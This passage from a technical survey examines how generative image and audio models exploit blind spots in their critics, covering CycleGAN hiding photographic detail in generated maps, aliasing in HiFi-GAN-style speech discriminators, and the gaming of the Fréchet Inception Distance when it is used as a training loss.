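Discriminators built on existing image networks gave FIDs between 28.6 and 31.0, while those trained from scratch gave FIDs between 32.5 and 33.5, close to the result without any discriminator. The comparison is not entirely fair, because one of the discriminators trained from scratch worked at a width of 256 pixels on images 512 pixels wide and so lost the upper half of the frequencies.

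The same procedure added almost no fine detail to two latent diffusion models, whose decoders stayed fixed during training. The high frequencies' share of the power rose only from 2.2% to 2.3% in SANA and fell from 2.1% to 1.9% in PixArt-α. To find out why, Lin and colleagues made small changes to PixArt-α's compressed images. After decoding, the response at high frequencies was 3.5 to 11 times weaker than for matched changes made directly to pixels.

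This corresponds to small entries in the matrix $JJ^\top$ from the section on forecasting. The decoder lies between the parameters being trained and the final pixels, so a discriminator can reward more texture with little effect on the output. The decoder test requires no adversarial training, so a developer could run it in advance, although Lin and colleagues used it to explain results they already had.

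## How CycleGAN hid photographs inside maps

The spectral errors in the previous sections were mostly by-products of how generators enlarge images. But in CycleGAN, a system that translates images from one style to another, the training loss rewarded a faint high-frequency pattern because it carried information needed to reconstruct the original image.

### Translating without paired examples

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN for tasks without matching pairs of images. In one task, it learned to turn aerial photographs of the New York area into maps and back. The training set had about 1,100 images of each kind, with no labels showing which photograph matched which map.

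CycleGAN trains two generators together. Call them $M$, which turns a photograph $x$ into a map, and $P$, which turns a map $y$ into a photograph. One discriminator compares generated maps with real maps, and another does the same for photographs. The discriminators can't ensure that a map shows the right place, since $M$ could turn a photograph of a park into a convincing map of a harbour. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a cycle loss, which compares each image with the result of translating it there and back:

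$$\mathcal{L}_{cyc} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\|P(M(x)) - x\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_y\,\|M(P(y)) - y\|_1$$

The double bars stand for the absolute difference between pixels. The full loss is the two discriminators' losses plus 10 times the cycle loss. CycleGAN's designers hoped that $P$ could recover the photograph only if the map showed the right streets and buildings.

### Why the visible map is not enough

A map leaves out most of what a photograph contains, such as the colour of roofs and the position of single trees, so many different photographs correspond to the same map. Let $H$ be the entropy of a collection of images, roughly the number of bits needed on average to specify one. If $P$ recovers every photograph $x$ perfectly from its generated map $M(x)$, the generated maps must contain as much information as the photographs, so $H(M(x)) = H(x)$. If the generated maps also have the same distribution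 as real maps $y$, then $H(M(x)) = H(y)$. Both can't be true when photographs have more entropy than maps, so no pair of generators can satisfy the whole loss.

Suppose half of all roofs have a brightness of 0.2 and half have 0.8, while real maps show every roof in the same grey. If $P$ receives only that grey, any guess between 0.2 and 0.8 has an average error of 0.3, no matter how long training lasts. But if $M$ makes the grey one level out of 256 lighter for bright roofs, $P$ can learn to detect the difference and the error disappears.

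The code can reduce the generator's total loss even if it lowers the discriminator's score. In the version of the adversarial loss that Zhu and colleagues used, the generator's term is $(D-1)^2$, which is 0 for an output that the discriminator fully accepts and 1 for one that it scores at 0. If such roofs cover a tenth of the picture, the code lowers the weighted cycle loss by $10 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.3$. A drop in the discriminator's score from 1 to 0.5 would add only 0.25 to the adversarial term.

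The map also has plenty of room for a hidden code. A colour image 256 pixels wide and high has 196,608 brightness values. Changing each value by at most one level can store one bit per value, or 24 kilobytes in total, roughly the size of a good-quality JPEG of the original photograph.

### Finding the hidden signal

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* that CycleGAN had learned such a code. (Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.) They trained the system on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, then tested it on new photographs. One contained a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed that area as solid grey, but the dots reappeared in the reconstructed photograph. Nearly every test photograph gave a similar result. When they increased the local contrast of a generated map, fine variation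 became visible in areas that had looked empty.

To locate the information, they added random noise $z$ to the generated maps and measured how much the reconstruction changed, averaged over 50 photographs:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\,\|P(M(x)+z) - P(M(x))\|_1$$

Adding noise to the map with a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction, but smooth noise, which varied little between neighbouring pixels, had almost no effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in a faint high-frequency signal.

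To examine the code itself, Chu and colleagues pasted a tree onto a field at two spots and recorded how each tree changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, $P$ produced a photograph with both trees and no unexpected artefacts. Small signals therefore combined almost linearly. But adding one of these changes to the map of another place did not reliably produce a tree, so the code was not simply a fixed symbol for "tree".

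Researchers could start with almost any map and adjust its pixels until $P$, the network that turns maps into photographs, produced a photograph of their choice, while the map looked the same to a person. As training went on, smaller adjustments were enough. $P$ became more sensitive to faint signals, which made them easier for $M$, the network that turns photographs into maps, to use. The cycle loss rewards $M$ and $P$ together for improving their hidden code, whereas a discriminator is trained to oppose its generator.

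### What a forecaster could have known

The cycle loss behaves like a critic with a spurious preference, as defined in the first section, because it rewards any information that $P$ can recover, whether or not a person can see it in the map. A forecaster could have identified this incentive before training by losslessly compressing both image collections and comparing the file sizes. Much larger files for the photographs would suggest that training will reward $M$ for putting extra information in its maps.

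The mismatch between photographs and maps doesn't determine where in the map $M$ hides the photograph's details. $M$ might have encoded roof colours in the exact shade of parks or in small shifts of the roads. There is evidence that discriminators miss faint frequencies, so fine texture is the best guess. The generators' upsampling layers, which insert zeros, could also produce fine texture easily.

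The second half of the forecast is an inference. Chu and colleagues did not measure how the discriminator responded to the hidden signal, and the tests of discriminators in the previous section came three or four years later and used other GANs. *AI Finds A Way*, a 2026 collection of unintended solutions found by AI systems, says the generated map fooled the discriminator because it looked exactly as a map should, but how a map looks to a person is poor evidence of how a discriminator will classify it. Real maps have large areas of flat colour, where an ideal discriminator would detect even slight variation.

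The discriminator may also have detected the signal but failed to prevent it because the cycle loss outweighed the adversarial loss, as in the roof example. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) suggests that detection is also difficult because the discriminator never receives a real and a generated map of the same place. To tell whether the discriminator missed the signal or its loss was outweighed, a tester could add the hidden pattern to real maps at several stages of training. A sharp drop in the discriminator's score would suggest that its loss was outweighed.

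CycleGAN can also hide a signal when there is no mismatch in information between the two sets of images. Bashkirova and colleagues trained it to replace one computer-generated actor with another in the same pose and setting, so each image had exactly one correct translation, and they still found a hidden signal. A forecaster who looked only for a mismatch would have missed this case. The signal may appear because a faint copy of the original is easier to learn than a correct translation.

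### Disrupting the signal with noise

Slight noise destroys the signal, so an obvious remedy is to add noise to the map during training, before $P$ receives it. Bashkirova and colleagues tried this using noise with a standard deviation of about 8 brightness levels. Separately, they tried an extra discriminator that receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and must identify the reconstruction.

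To estimate how much information was still hidden, the researchers replaced each pixel of a generated map with the nearest colour from the palette of real maps, which removes faint variation but keeps the visible content. They then measured how much the reconstruction error rose.

| Training method, aerial photographs and maps | Rise in error after removing faint variation | Accuracy of the maps |
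|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CycleGAN | 21.8 | 23.3% |
| With noise | 12.3 | 24.2% |
| With the extra discriminator | 7.5 | 24.1% |

Both remedies reduced the hiding but made the maps only slightly more accurate. The run with the extra discriminator used weights of 1 and 2 for the two halves of the cycle loss instead of 10. Lower weights reduce the reward for hiding, so they may account for some of that run's improvement.

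Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022), in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, used a similar remedy for street scenes, where the "map" labels each pixel as road, car, traffic sign and so on. They measured success by the average overlap between predicted and correct regions. Adding a cycle loss to an ordinary segmentation network lowered the overlap from 40.2% to 39.4%. When they rounded the network's class scores to four levels before reconstructing the photograph, the overlap rose to 45.1%, and the network began to recognise traffic signs and buses. Rounding to two levels cut the overlap to 7.7%.

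Rounding is assumed to have removed the hidden information, but some may have survived, because the reconstructed photographs were almost as accurate as before (25.30 decibels, compared with 25.37). The network produces 20 class scores per pixel, so even with only four levels per score, each pixel can hold 40 bits, while a pixel in an ordinary colour photograph has only 24. The gain in overlap is also uncertain, because random noise at nine strengths gave overlaps between 38.7% and 42.1% with no clear trend.

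*High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (2021) reports that flipping, rotating or recolouring the intermediate image did not stop the first generator from hiding information in it. These changes leave most of the fine pattern intact, so the second generator can presumably learn to read the altered version. Adding random noise helped, but the edited faces lacked fine detail.

### Filtering out high frequencies

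Another approach is to remove the frequencies that carry the signal. Porav, Musat and Newman (2019) did this in *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs* by placing a denoising network between the two generators. They found that the resulting images were better training data for a system that interprets night-time scenes.

In *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023), Utz, Weise and colleagues used a simpler filter for microscope images of cell nuclei. They wanted CycleGAN to turn masks, simple drawings of ellipses, into realistic images, so that another network could learn from the images and masks to find nuclei in real samples. In one severe case, the generated image showed a single nucleus, yet the second generator recovered almost the entire original mask. An image with missing nuclei can still look realistic, so the discriminator was unlikely to reject it. Here too, a faithful solution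 seems possible, because an image can show every nucleus in its mask.

The filter applies a cosine transform and sets the highest 50% of frequencies to zero. Only the second generator receives the filtered image, while the discriminator still receives the unfiltered one. The next table shows how well a network trained on the synthetic images found nuclei in real ones. Precision is the share of its detections that were correct, recall is the share of real nuclei it found, and the F1 score combines the two.

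| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 score | F1 score, stricter matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CycleGAN | 74.3% | 63.7% | 68.6% | 43.3% |
| Frequency filter | 94.0% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 67.4% |
| Denoising network | 92.3% | 62.8% | 74.7% | 62.4% |
| Random noise | 87.0% | 39.8% | 50.3% | 44.5% |

The filter greatly reduced false detections but slightly lowered recall. CycleGAN still left out some nuclei from the original mask, but the recovered mask now matched the nuclei visible in the image, so Utz and colleagues used the recovered masks as labels. On a second, more uniform set of images, where CycleGAN hid less even without the filter, the F1 score rose only from 92.1% to 94.1%. Random noise gave such variable results over three runs that its averages mean little.

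The filter also removes real detail, such as small bright spots inside nuclei. Utz and colleagues argue that the second generator can recover a mask without them. The loss could matter more for maps, where the same filter would blur lettering and thin lines.

Utz and colleagues observed no hidden signal in the half of the frequencies still available after filtering. This may be indirect evidence that the discriminator is more sensitive to patterns at lower frequencies, as assumed in the forecast, but those frequencies may simply be harder for the generators to use.

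### Giving the extra information its own channel

Noise and filters make hiding information harder, but training still rewards it. Chu and colleagues suggested giving maps an extra channel that could hold the missing information openly. In *StegoGAN*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed a related method. One of their tasks used French maps with printed place names, which don't appear in aerial photographs. When CycleGAN turns such a map into a photograph, it has to hide the names in the photograph to recover them later. When it turns a photograph into a map, it adds made-up names so that the discriminator will classify the map as real.

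StegoGAN adds a small network that identifies information with no counterpart in the photograph and passes it directly to the second generator. Noise added to the generated photograph disrupts any hidden copy. On test maps without place names, 74.8% of pixels were within 5 brightness levels of the correct value, compared with 57.6% for CycleGAN. In a similar test on brain scans of healthy tissue, a detector wrongly identified 1.1 pixels per 10,000 as tumour, down from 21.9. The method needs careful tuning, because too strong a limit on the information passed directly brings invented features back.

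Researchers still use cycle losses. *CycleDiff* (2025) applies one to diffusion models, and *L0-Norm-Based CycleGAN for Unpaired Brain CT-to-MR Synthesis* (2026) uses one to turn CT scans of the brain into MR images. MR images show differences between soft tissues that are faint or absent in CT, so training a model to translate from MR to CT and back rewards hiding those details in the CT image, just as training on photographs and maps rewards hiding photographic detail in the map. A developer can check for a hidden signal by adding noise of a few brightness levels to the intermediate scan and measuring how much the reconstruction changes.

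## How downsampling in speech discriminators confuses high and low frequencies

Some speech discriminators have a blind spot that researchers can calculate before training from how the discriminators sample their input. Nobody has measured whether CycleGAN's discriminator missed the signal hidden in its maps.

### Why speech discriminators thin out the waveform

A vocoder turns a compact description of speech into sound. The description is usually a mel-spectrogram, which records the energy in each of about 80 frequency bands at successive moments. The output is a waveform, a long row of values called samples. *HiFi-GAN* (Kong, Kim and Bae, 2020) trained a widely used vocoder on speech with about 22,050 samples a second. Its generator must produce 256 samples for every 80 numbers it receives.

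A single speech sound can last more than 100 milliseconds, or over 2,200 samples, so a discriminator that works on every sample needs a very wide receptive field to judge it. Many speech discriminators therefore work on downsampled copies of the waveform, much as image discriminators shrink pictures. Downsampling also directs training towards low frequencies, which matter most to how speech sounds.

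HiFi-GAN has two such discriminators. The multi-period discriminator has five branches, which split the waveform into 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11 columns. In a branch with p columns, each column holds every p-th sample, so the branch keeps every sample, but its filters never combine different columns. The multi-scale discriminator has one branch for the full waveform and two for copies that it smooths by averaging and then downsamples by factors of 2 and 4.

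Both discriminators are useful. When Kong and colleagues removed only the multi-period discriminator, listeners' average rating fell from 4.10 to 2.28 on a scale from 1 to 5. Removing only the multi-scale discriminator lowered it to 3.74.

### The arithmetic of aliasing

Suppose a branch keeps every eighth sample. It then has 22,050 / 8 = 2,756.25 samples a second, which can represent frequencies only up to half that rate, about 1,378 Hz (cycles per second). A tone of 2,000 Hz is too high. If $n$ counts the samples that remain, the tone's values are

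$$\cos\left(2\pi n\,\frac{2000}{2756.25}\right) = \cos\left(2\pi n - 2\pi n\,\frac{756.25}{2756.25}\right) = \cos\left(2\pi n\,\frac{756.25}{2756.25}\right)$$

The second step holds because $n$ is a whole number and a cosine repeats after every full cycle. The remaining samples are exactly those of a 756 Hz tone, so the branch cannot tell the two tones apart. Six more frequencies, from about 3,513 to 10,269 Hz, also give the same samples. The other columns don't help, because each also contains a 756 Hz tone. The two tones produce different timing between columns, but the filters never compare columns.

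The usual way to prevent aliasing is to filter out high frequencies before thinning. Averaging each block of eight samples does this poorly. A filter bank, which uses long, carefully designed filters to split the waveform into frequency bands, does it much better. The table shows how much of each tone's amplitude remains in the thinned copy.

| Method | 756 Hz tone | 2,000 Hz tone, now at 756 Hz |
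|---|---|---|
| Plain thinning | 100% | 100% |
| Averaging eight samples, then thinning | 88% | 34% |
| Lowest band of a good filter bank | Nearly 100% | Less than 0.001% |

The filter bank's lowest band prevents the confusion by removing the 2,000 Hz tone, so a branch that receives only this band cannot detect errors at that frequency. Other branches must therefore cover the higher bands.

### A blind branch in a discriminator that can still see

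The branches of HiFi-GAN's discriminator confuse different frequencies. A 2,000 Hz tone stays at 2,000 Hz in the branches that downsample by 2, 3 and 5, but appears at 1,150 Hz when the factor is 7 and at about 5 Hz when it is 11. A 756 Hz tone stays at 756 Hz in all five branches. The whole discriminator can therefore distinguish tones that a single branch would confuse.

If two tones match after downsampling by 2, they also match after downsampling by 4, 8, 16 or 32, which may be one reason why prime numbers work well as downsampling factors. When Kong and colleagues used these powers of two instead of primes, the average rating fell from 4.10 to 3.90.

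They also trained each discriminator to classify pure tones between 1 and 8,000 Hz, after labelling 0.1% of the frequencies as false. On new tones, half of them false, the multi-period discriminator was right 85% of the time and the multi-scale one 50%, no better than chance. In another test, the generator consisted of 1,000 adjustable values that had to match a simple ripple. Training it by comparing thinned versions of the two signals gave a close match, while comparing averaged versions left noise. Averaging had removed so much high-frequency content that a poor match and the original looked similar in some branches of the discriminator.

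So plain thinning beat averaging in both tests, even though it causes aliasing. Kong and colleagues noted the aliasing in 2020 but did not predict any fault from it.

### Avocodo's two replacement discriminators

Bak, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Avocodo*, investigated two faults in existing vocoders. They traced the first, a mirror image of the low frequencies in the high ones, to the generator's upsampling layers. They attributed the second, inaccurate pitch, partly to aliasing in the discriminators. When they kept only every eighth sample of real speech, high frequencies appeared as low ones and distorted the harmonics, the regularly spaced tones that make up a voiced sound. Downsampling by averaging protected the lowest harmonics but distorted those above 800 Hz, which a filter bank preserved well.

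Avocodo uses a generator like HiFi-GAN's with two new discriminators. The first takes as input the finished waveform, filtered copies of it at half and quarter rate, and intermediate waveforms the generator produces at those lower rates. This pushes the generator to remove upsampling errors at each stage. The second discriminator receives the waveform split into frequency bands. Three of its parts track changes over time, one in all 16 bands, one in the lowest 11, and one in the lowest 6. A fourth covers relationships among 64 narrower bands.

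Listeners rated Avocodo higher than HiFi-GAN on all three datasets.

| Speech | HiFi-GAN | Avocodo | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker from the training data | 4.15 | 4.26 | 4.36 |
| New English speakers | 3.94 | 4.08 | 4.17 |
| New Korean speakers | 3.81 | 3.97 | 4.69 |

The margins of error were 0.05 to 0.09, so the first difference is fairly small. Bak and colleagues then trained a smaller version of the generator with one discriminator at a time. The generators trained with the two old discriminators scored 3.74 and 3.68, and those trained with the two new ones scored 4.16 and 4.13. This is good evidence that the choice of discriminator affects quality, although one of the new discriminators also had a different loss weight. But the ratings don't show which fault improved.

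The most direct evidence about aliasing comes from singing. HiFi-GAN failed to reproduce a sung pitch above 750 Hz, while Avocodo reproduced it correctly. Aliasing could plausibly cause trouble with high notes. At 22,050 samples a second, the discriminator branch that downsamples by a factor of 11 can represent frequencies only up to 1,002 Hz, so the second harmonic of a 750 Hz note, at 1,500 Hz, appears as a false tone at about 505 Hz, below the note itself. But this doesn't explain why the failure should begin at 750 Hz, since lower notes also have harmonics that alias to lower frequencies.

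The improvement in pitch is also less clear for ordinary speech. Bak and colleagues measured a pitch error of 33.98 for Avocodo and 35.96 for HiFi-GAN. *FA-GAN* (Shen, Ren and Sun, 2024) trained both for the same number of steps and found Avocodo slightly worse on the same single-speaker dataset, at 35.24 compared with 34.69, but better on new speakers, at 41.34 compared with 42.90.

### HILCodec changes the thinning step

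Ahn, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *HILCodec*, reached a similar diagnosis for audio codecs, which compress sound and then reconstruct it. They argued that plain thinning causes aliasing, and that averaging weakens frequencies it should keep and lets through others it should remove.

Their discriminator splits the sound into $N$ bands, then keeps every $N$th sample of each band. Its branches use 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 bands, and each branch applies the same network to all its bands. No filter separates neighbouring bands perfectly, but the band edges fall at different frequencies in different branches, so one branch can cover frequencies that are distorted at the edges of another's bands.

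Ahn and colleagues trained the same generator with several sets of discriminators. Eleven listeners rated the results from 0 to 100.

| Discriminators | Rating |
|---|---|
| Filter bank, with a spectrogram discriminator | 82.8 |
| Plain thinning, with the same spectrogram discriminator | 72.7 |
| Avocodo's pair | 77.8 |
| HiFi-GAN's pair | 73.5 |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison. Ahn and colleagues say the two differ only in the filter bank before thinning, but the original multi-period discriminator also lacks a full-rate branch. If they didn't add one, that difference could account for part of the ten-point gain. The gain is large either way, but the listeners judged overall quality, so they may have heard an improvement other than reduced aliasing.

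Other discriminators also avoid simply dropping samples. *Fre-GAN* (2021) shortens the waveform with a wavelet transform instead. *High-Fidelity Audio Compression with Improved RVQGAN* (2023) reports that splitting a discriminator's spectrogram into bands reduced aliasing artefacts and slightly improved high frequencies.

### Aliasing inside the generator

A generator can produce aliasing even if its discriminator has none. *Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies two sources, one of which is upsampling by inserting zeros. This adds mirrored copies of the original frequencies, as it does in images. For example, doubling the rate from 11,025 to 22,050 samples a second gives a 2,000 Hz tone a mirrored copy at 9,025 Hz.

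The other source is the activation function, the simple nonlinear step between a network's layers. A common one sets negative values to zero. Applied to a pure tone $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ grows steadily with time, it gives

$$\max(0,\sin\theta) = \frac{1}{\pi} + \frac{1}{2}\sin\theta - \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\frac{\cos 2\theta}{3} + \frac{\cos 4\theta}{15} + \frac{\cos 6\theta}{35} + \dots\right)$$

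The terms in brackets are new tones at every even multiple of the original frequency. For a 4,000 Hz tone at 22,050 samples a second, they are at 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 Hz and so on. The 16,000 Hz tone folds down to 6,050 Hz, with about 4% of the original amplitude, and the 24,000 Hz tone folds down to 1,950 Hz, with about 2%. A generator has many such steps, so these errors can build up.

Gu and colleagues replaced both parts. Their activation function works at twice the sampling rate and averages its output between neighbouring samples, which weakens the highest frequencies before they can fold. Their upsampling layer has a fixed filter that removes the mirrored copy. They used artificial notes to measure aliasing in each part separately, then trained complete vocoders on singing, changing one part at a time. All versions kept the same discriminators, including HiFi-GAN's two types. Listeners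 compared each version with the full model on a scale from −3 to 3.

| Part used instead | Aliasing of the replacement | Aliasing of the new part | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeakyReLU activation | −25.3 dB | −46.0 dB | −1.45 |
| ELU activation | −44.8 dB | −46.0 dB | −0.93 |
| SnakeBeta activation | −39.6 dB | −46.0 dB | −0.52 |
| Upsampling by inserting zeros | −21.7 dB | −53.9 dB | −0.15 |

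A lower decibel value means less aliasing. The generator matters, since changing only its activation function made a large difference. But the measured aliasing predicts the ratings poorly. ELU produced less aliasing than SnakeBeta yet sounded worse, and the upsampling layer with by far the most aliasing lowered the rating by only 0.15 points. SnakeBeta contains a repeating wave, which suits sound, so its shape may matter more than its aliasing. Gu and colleagues tested the upsampling layer with random filters, and training may have changed those filters to remove much of the mirrored copy.

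Shen and colleagues also blamed upsampling and considered better discriminators only a limited remedy. But restoring the ordinary upsampling layer in their vocoder raised the spectral error only from 0.808 to 0.835 and barely changed the pitch error. There is also evidence that the discriminator matters more than the generator for overall quality. *Neural Synthesis of Footsteps Sound Effects with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) cites earlier work by You and colleagues, in which six generators performed very similarly when trained with HiFi-GAN's discriminator.

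### Has anyone isolated the discriminator's effect?

A decisive experiment would remove only the aliasing from the discriminator and check whether the predicted pitch errors disappear, but none of these studies quite does this.

In *JenGAN*, Cho, Lee and Jung (2024) trained networks with the signal shifted slightly in time before each block and shifted back afterwards, using filters that discourage aliasing. They applied this to HiFi-GAN's generator, its discriminators or both, and trained each version on 1% of a 24-hour speech dataset.

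| Where Cho and colleagues applied the method | Pitch error |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 42.95 |
| Generator only | 43.18 |
| Discriminators only | 42.26 |
| Both | 35.63 |

Changing the discriminators alone hardly affected the pitch error, whereas changing both networks reduced it by 17%. This suggests that the causes interact, perhaps because a generator that produces aliasing can't make full use of a better training signal. But the dataset was tiny, and the method encourages the network to avoid aliasing but doesn't guarantee it.

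Xu, Huang and Zeng (2025), in *A Universal Harmonic Discriminator for High-quality GAN-based Vocoder*, left HiFi-GAN's generator unchanged and added a discriminator that groups frequencies into harmonics. On singers absent from the training data, the pitch error fell from 50.96 to 43.04. In one example, the original vocoder produced aliasing artefacts and a pitch error, and the new discriminator corrected both. The generator could evidently produce better harmonics when it received a better training signal, as Jung and Keuper had found for image spectra. But HiFi-GAN's original discriminators were still in use and still had aliasing, so the experiment shows that an extra discriminator can compensate for the fault, but not that aliasing caused it.

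The calculation has been only partly tested as a forecast. It correctly identifies which tones a branch will confuse, and Kong and colleagues had noted the aliasing before Bak and colleagues reported the failure on high notes. But nobody used the calculation to predict that failure, and Bak and colleagues made their measurements after finding faults in existing vocoders. A researcher could test it properly with the two versions of HILCodec, one trained with a filter bank and one without. The test would be to list the frequencies that unfiltered downsampling confuses, pass steady notes through both versions, and measure whether false tones appear at those frequencies only in the version trained without the filter bank.

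## The Fréchet Inception Distance, first audited and then used as a training loss

Earlier sections used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) only to compare finished generators. Researchers published a detailed audit of its blind spots in 2022, four years before anyone trained generators on it at scale. This order makes FID a better test of forecasting than the GAN and vocoder cases, where most measurements came after the faults.

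### What the formula compares

To compute FID, researchers pass real and generated images, usually 50,000 of each, through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet's photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. Just before its last layer, the network describes each image with 2,048 numbers, its features. FID compares the two sets of features:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

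Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and generated images. The first term adds up the squared differences between these averages, so it grows if, say, the generated images contain too few wheels. $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second term is zero when the two covariance matrices are equal, and it grows if the generated images are too uniform or combine features differently from the real ones.

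With one feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If the feature has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in real images, and a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3 in generated ones, FID is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

FID compares only the mean and covariance of Inception's features, so it doesn't measure anything else about their distribution or anything the features don't record. It also scores whole sets of images, so a few badly deformed faces among 50,000 hardly change it.

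### The 2022 audit

In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) first made heat maps showing where a change to an image would alter FID most. They computed the statistics of 49,999 generated images, added one more image, and took the gradient of FID with respect to Inception's internal feature maps for that image.

ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so Inception labels portraits as "seat belt", "bow tie" or "mortarboard", for example, and the heat maps were brightest on those objects. Averaged over 50,000 generated portraits, FID was more sensitive to the area around the face than to the face itself. Pictures of cats gave more sensible maps, because ImageNet has several classes of cat. To check the method, the researchers added noise to either the more or the less sensitive half of each portrait's pixels. FID rose more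 when the noise was in the more sensitive half.

They then tested how far they could lower FID without changing the generator. They made 250,000 faces with StyleGAN2, gave each one a weight, and adjusted the weights to minimise FID. They then drew 50,000 of them, using the weights as probabilities. This resembles the best-of-N test, except that it selects a whole set of images, because FID can't score a single one.

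The procedure cut FID on faces from 5.30 to 1.78. To check whether the images had improved, the researchers computed the same distance with features from ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier; SwAV, which learned visual features without labels; and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions.

| Generated images | FID before | FID after | Change with ResNet-50 | Change with SwAV | Change with CLIP |
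|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | −37.0% | −12.7% | −4.3% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −41.8% | −9.4% | −10.7% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −33.1% | −10.0% | −5.4% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −38.5% | −16.7% | −11.1% |

The selected faces looked no better than random ones, even though FID fell by 66%, which would normally count as a breakthrough. Faces with very high and very low weights contained artefacts in roughly equal proportions. The CLIP-based distance does respond to quality, since it differed by about 40% between two generators of visibly different quality.

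Much of the reduction in FID came from matching ImageNet classes. When the researchers chose weights only to match how often each class appeared among an image's few most probable classes, FID still fell sharply, while the CLIP-based distance hardly changed. Matching classes from the middle of the ranking had much less effect.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues call the room for such changes FID's "perceptual null space". FID rewards these changes although people can't see any improvement, so the term describes a spurious preference. The name could suggest an insensitivity instead, because the null space of a matrix contains the inputs that it maps to zero. The heat maps do point to a separate, partial insensitivity, since an error in a face affects FID less than one in a seat belt.

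### An accidental exploit in a GAN

A generator can exploit this preference without training on FID. Projected FastGAN, a GAN whose discriminator uses features from an ImageNet classifier, reached about the same FID as StyleGAN2 on faces. But people in an earlier study had preferred StyleGAN2's faces, and when Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared random samples, they found many more distortions in Projected FastGAN's. StyleGAN2 also scored better on the CLIP-based distance.

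Their explanation is that the pretrained discriminator pushes the generator to reproduce whatever ImageNet classifiers respond to, including details that don't matter in a portrait. The two systems use different generators, so the comparison doesn't isolate the discriminator's effect. Still, it shows that FID can be misleading when the critic used in training resembles the one used for evaluation. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues advised checking any improvement with a network not trained on ImageNet.

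### Small-scale training before the audit

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020) used FID as a training loss two years before the audit. In *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*, they found a fast way to compute its gradient from batches of 128 generated images. When they added FID to the loss of SNGAN, an older GAN, its FID on small photographs fell from 21.8 to 11.5. Two other GANs also improved.

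They then tried Glow, a generator that has no discriminator, and it produced unrealistic artefacts. They suspected that the GANs' discriminators had detected and penalised such artefacts. To test this, they trained SNGAN on FID again but removed the discriminator after 1,000 steps, and artefacts appeared too. This was early evidence that an adaptive critic can restrain a generator that is exploiting a frozen critic.

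FID could also improve images by itself. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj took a trained BigGAN, discarded its discriminator and continued training on FID alone. A bird without a beak gained something like a beak, and a headless dog gained a head, but some dogs ended up with two heads. The mean term can explain this, because it compares the average number of heads across all images. If one dog in ten has no head, giving another dog two restores the correct average. The covariance term would penalise the extra variation, but FID does not directly require each dog to have exactly one head.

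### Making FID trainable at scale

FID needs tens of thousands of images for a reliable estimate, while a training step usually handles about a thousand. FID uses a covariance matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, which 1,024 images can't determine. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that training a strong modern generator on FID computed separately for each batch made it worse, raising its FID from 3.31 to 3.84.

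FD-loss estimates the statistics from many past batches but computes the gradient only for the current one. One version stores the features of recently generated images in a queue. A queue of 50,000 lowered FID to 0.89. With 500,000, many stored features came from an outdated version of the generator, and FID fell only to 1.22.

The other version, which worked better, keeps a running average:

$$\mu_t = \beta\,\mu_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

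With $\beta = 0.999$, each new batch contributes 0.1% of the estimate, and 1,000 steps later it still has 37% of its original weight. A second running average is used to compute the covariance. The training algorithm treats the old part of each average as a constant, so it doesn't have to compute gradients for 50,000 images at once. This version lowered FID to 0.81.

Yang and colleagues used the method to continue training three families of finished generators on ImageNet. Training on FID alone brought the largest model in each family to 0.72, with each image made in a single step. Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set score 1.68, which is worse, even though generated images can't be more realistic than real photographs. The generators score better because FID compares each set with ImageNet's training images, and they had learned to match those images' statistics, whereas the validation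 photographs are just another sample.

### Whether the images improved

To check for improvement beyond FID, Yang and colleagues computed the Fréchet distance with six networks, including Inception and CLIP. They divided each distance by the one for real validation images and averaged the six ratios, so the validation images score 1.

| Generator, trained on FID alone | FID before | FID after | Average ratio before | Average ratio after |
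|---|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-B | 3.31 | 0.77 | 13.70 | 10.66 |
| pMF-H | 2.29 | 0.72 | 6.87 | 4.86 |
| iMF-XL | 1.82 | 0.72 | 8.39 | 6.01 |
| JiT-B | 3.71 | 0.76 | 15.65 | 22.48 |
| JiT-H | 1.97 | 0.72 | 7.66 | 10.18 |

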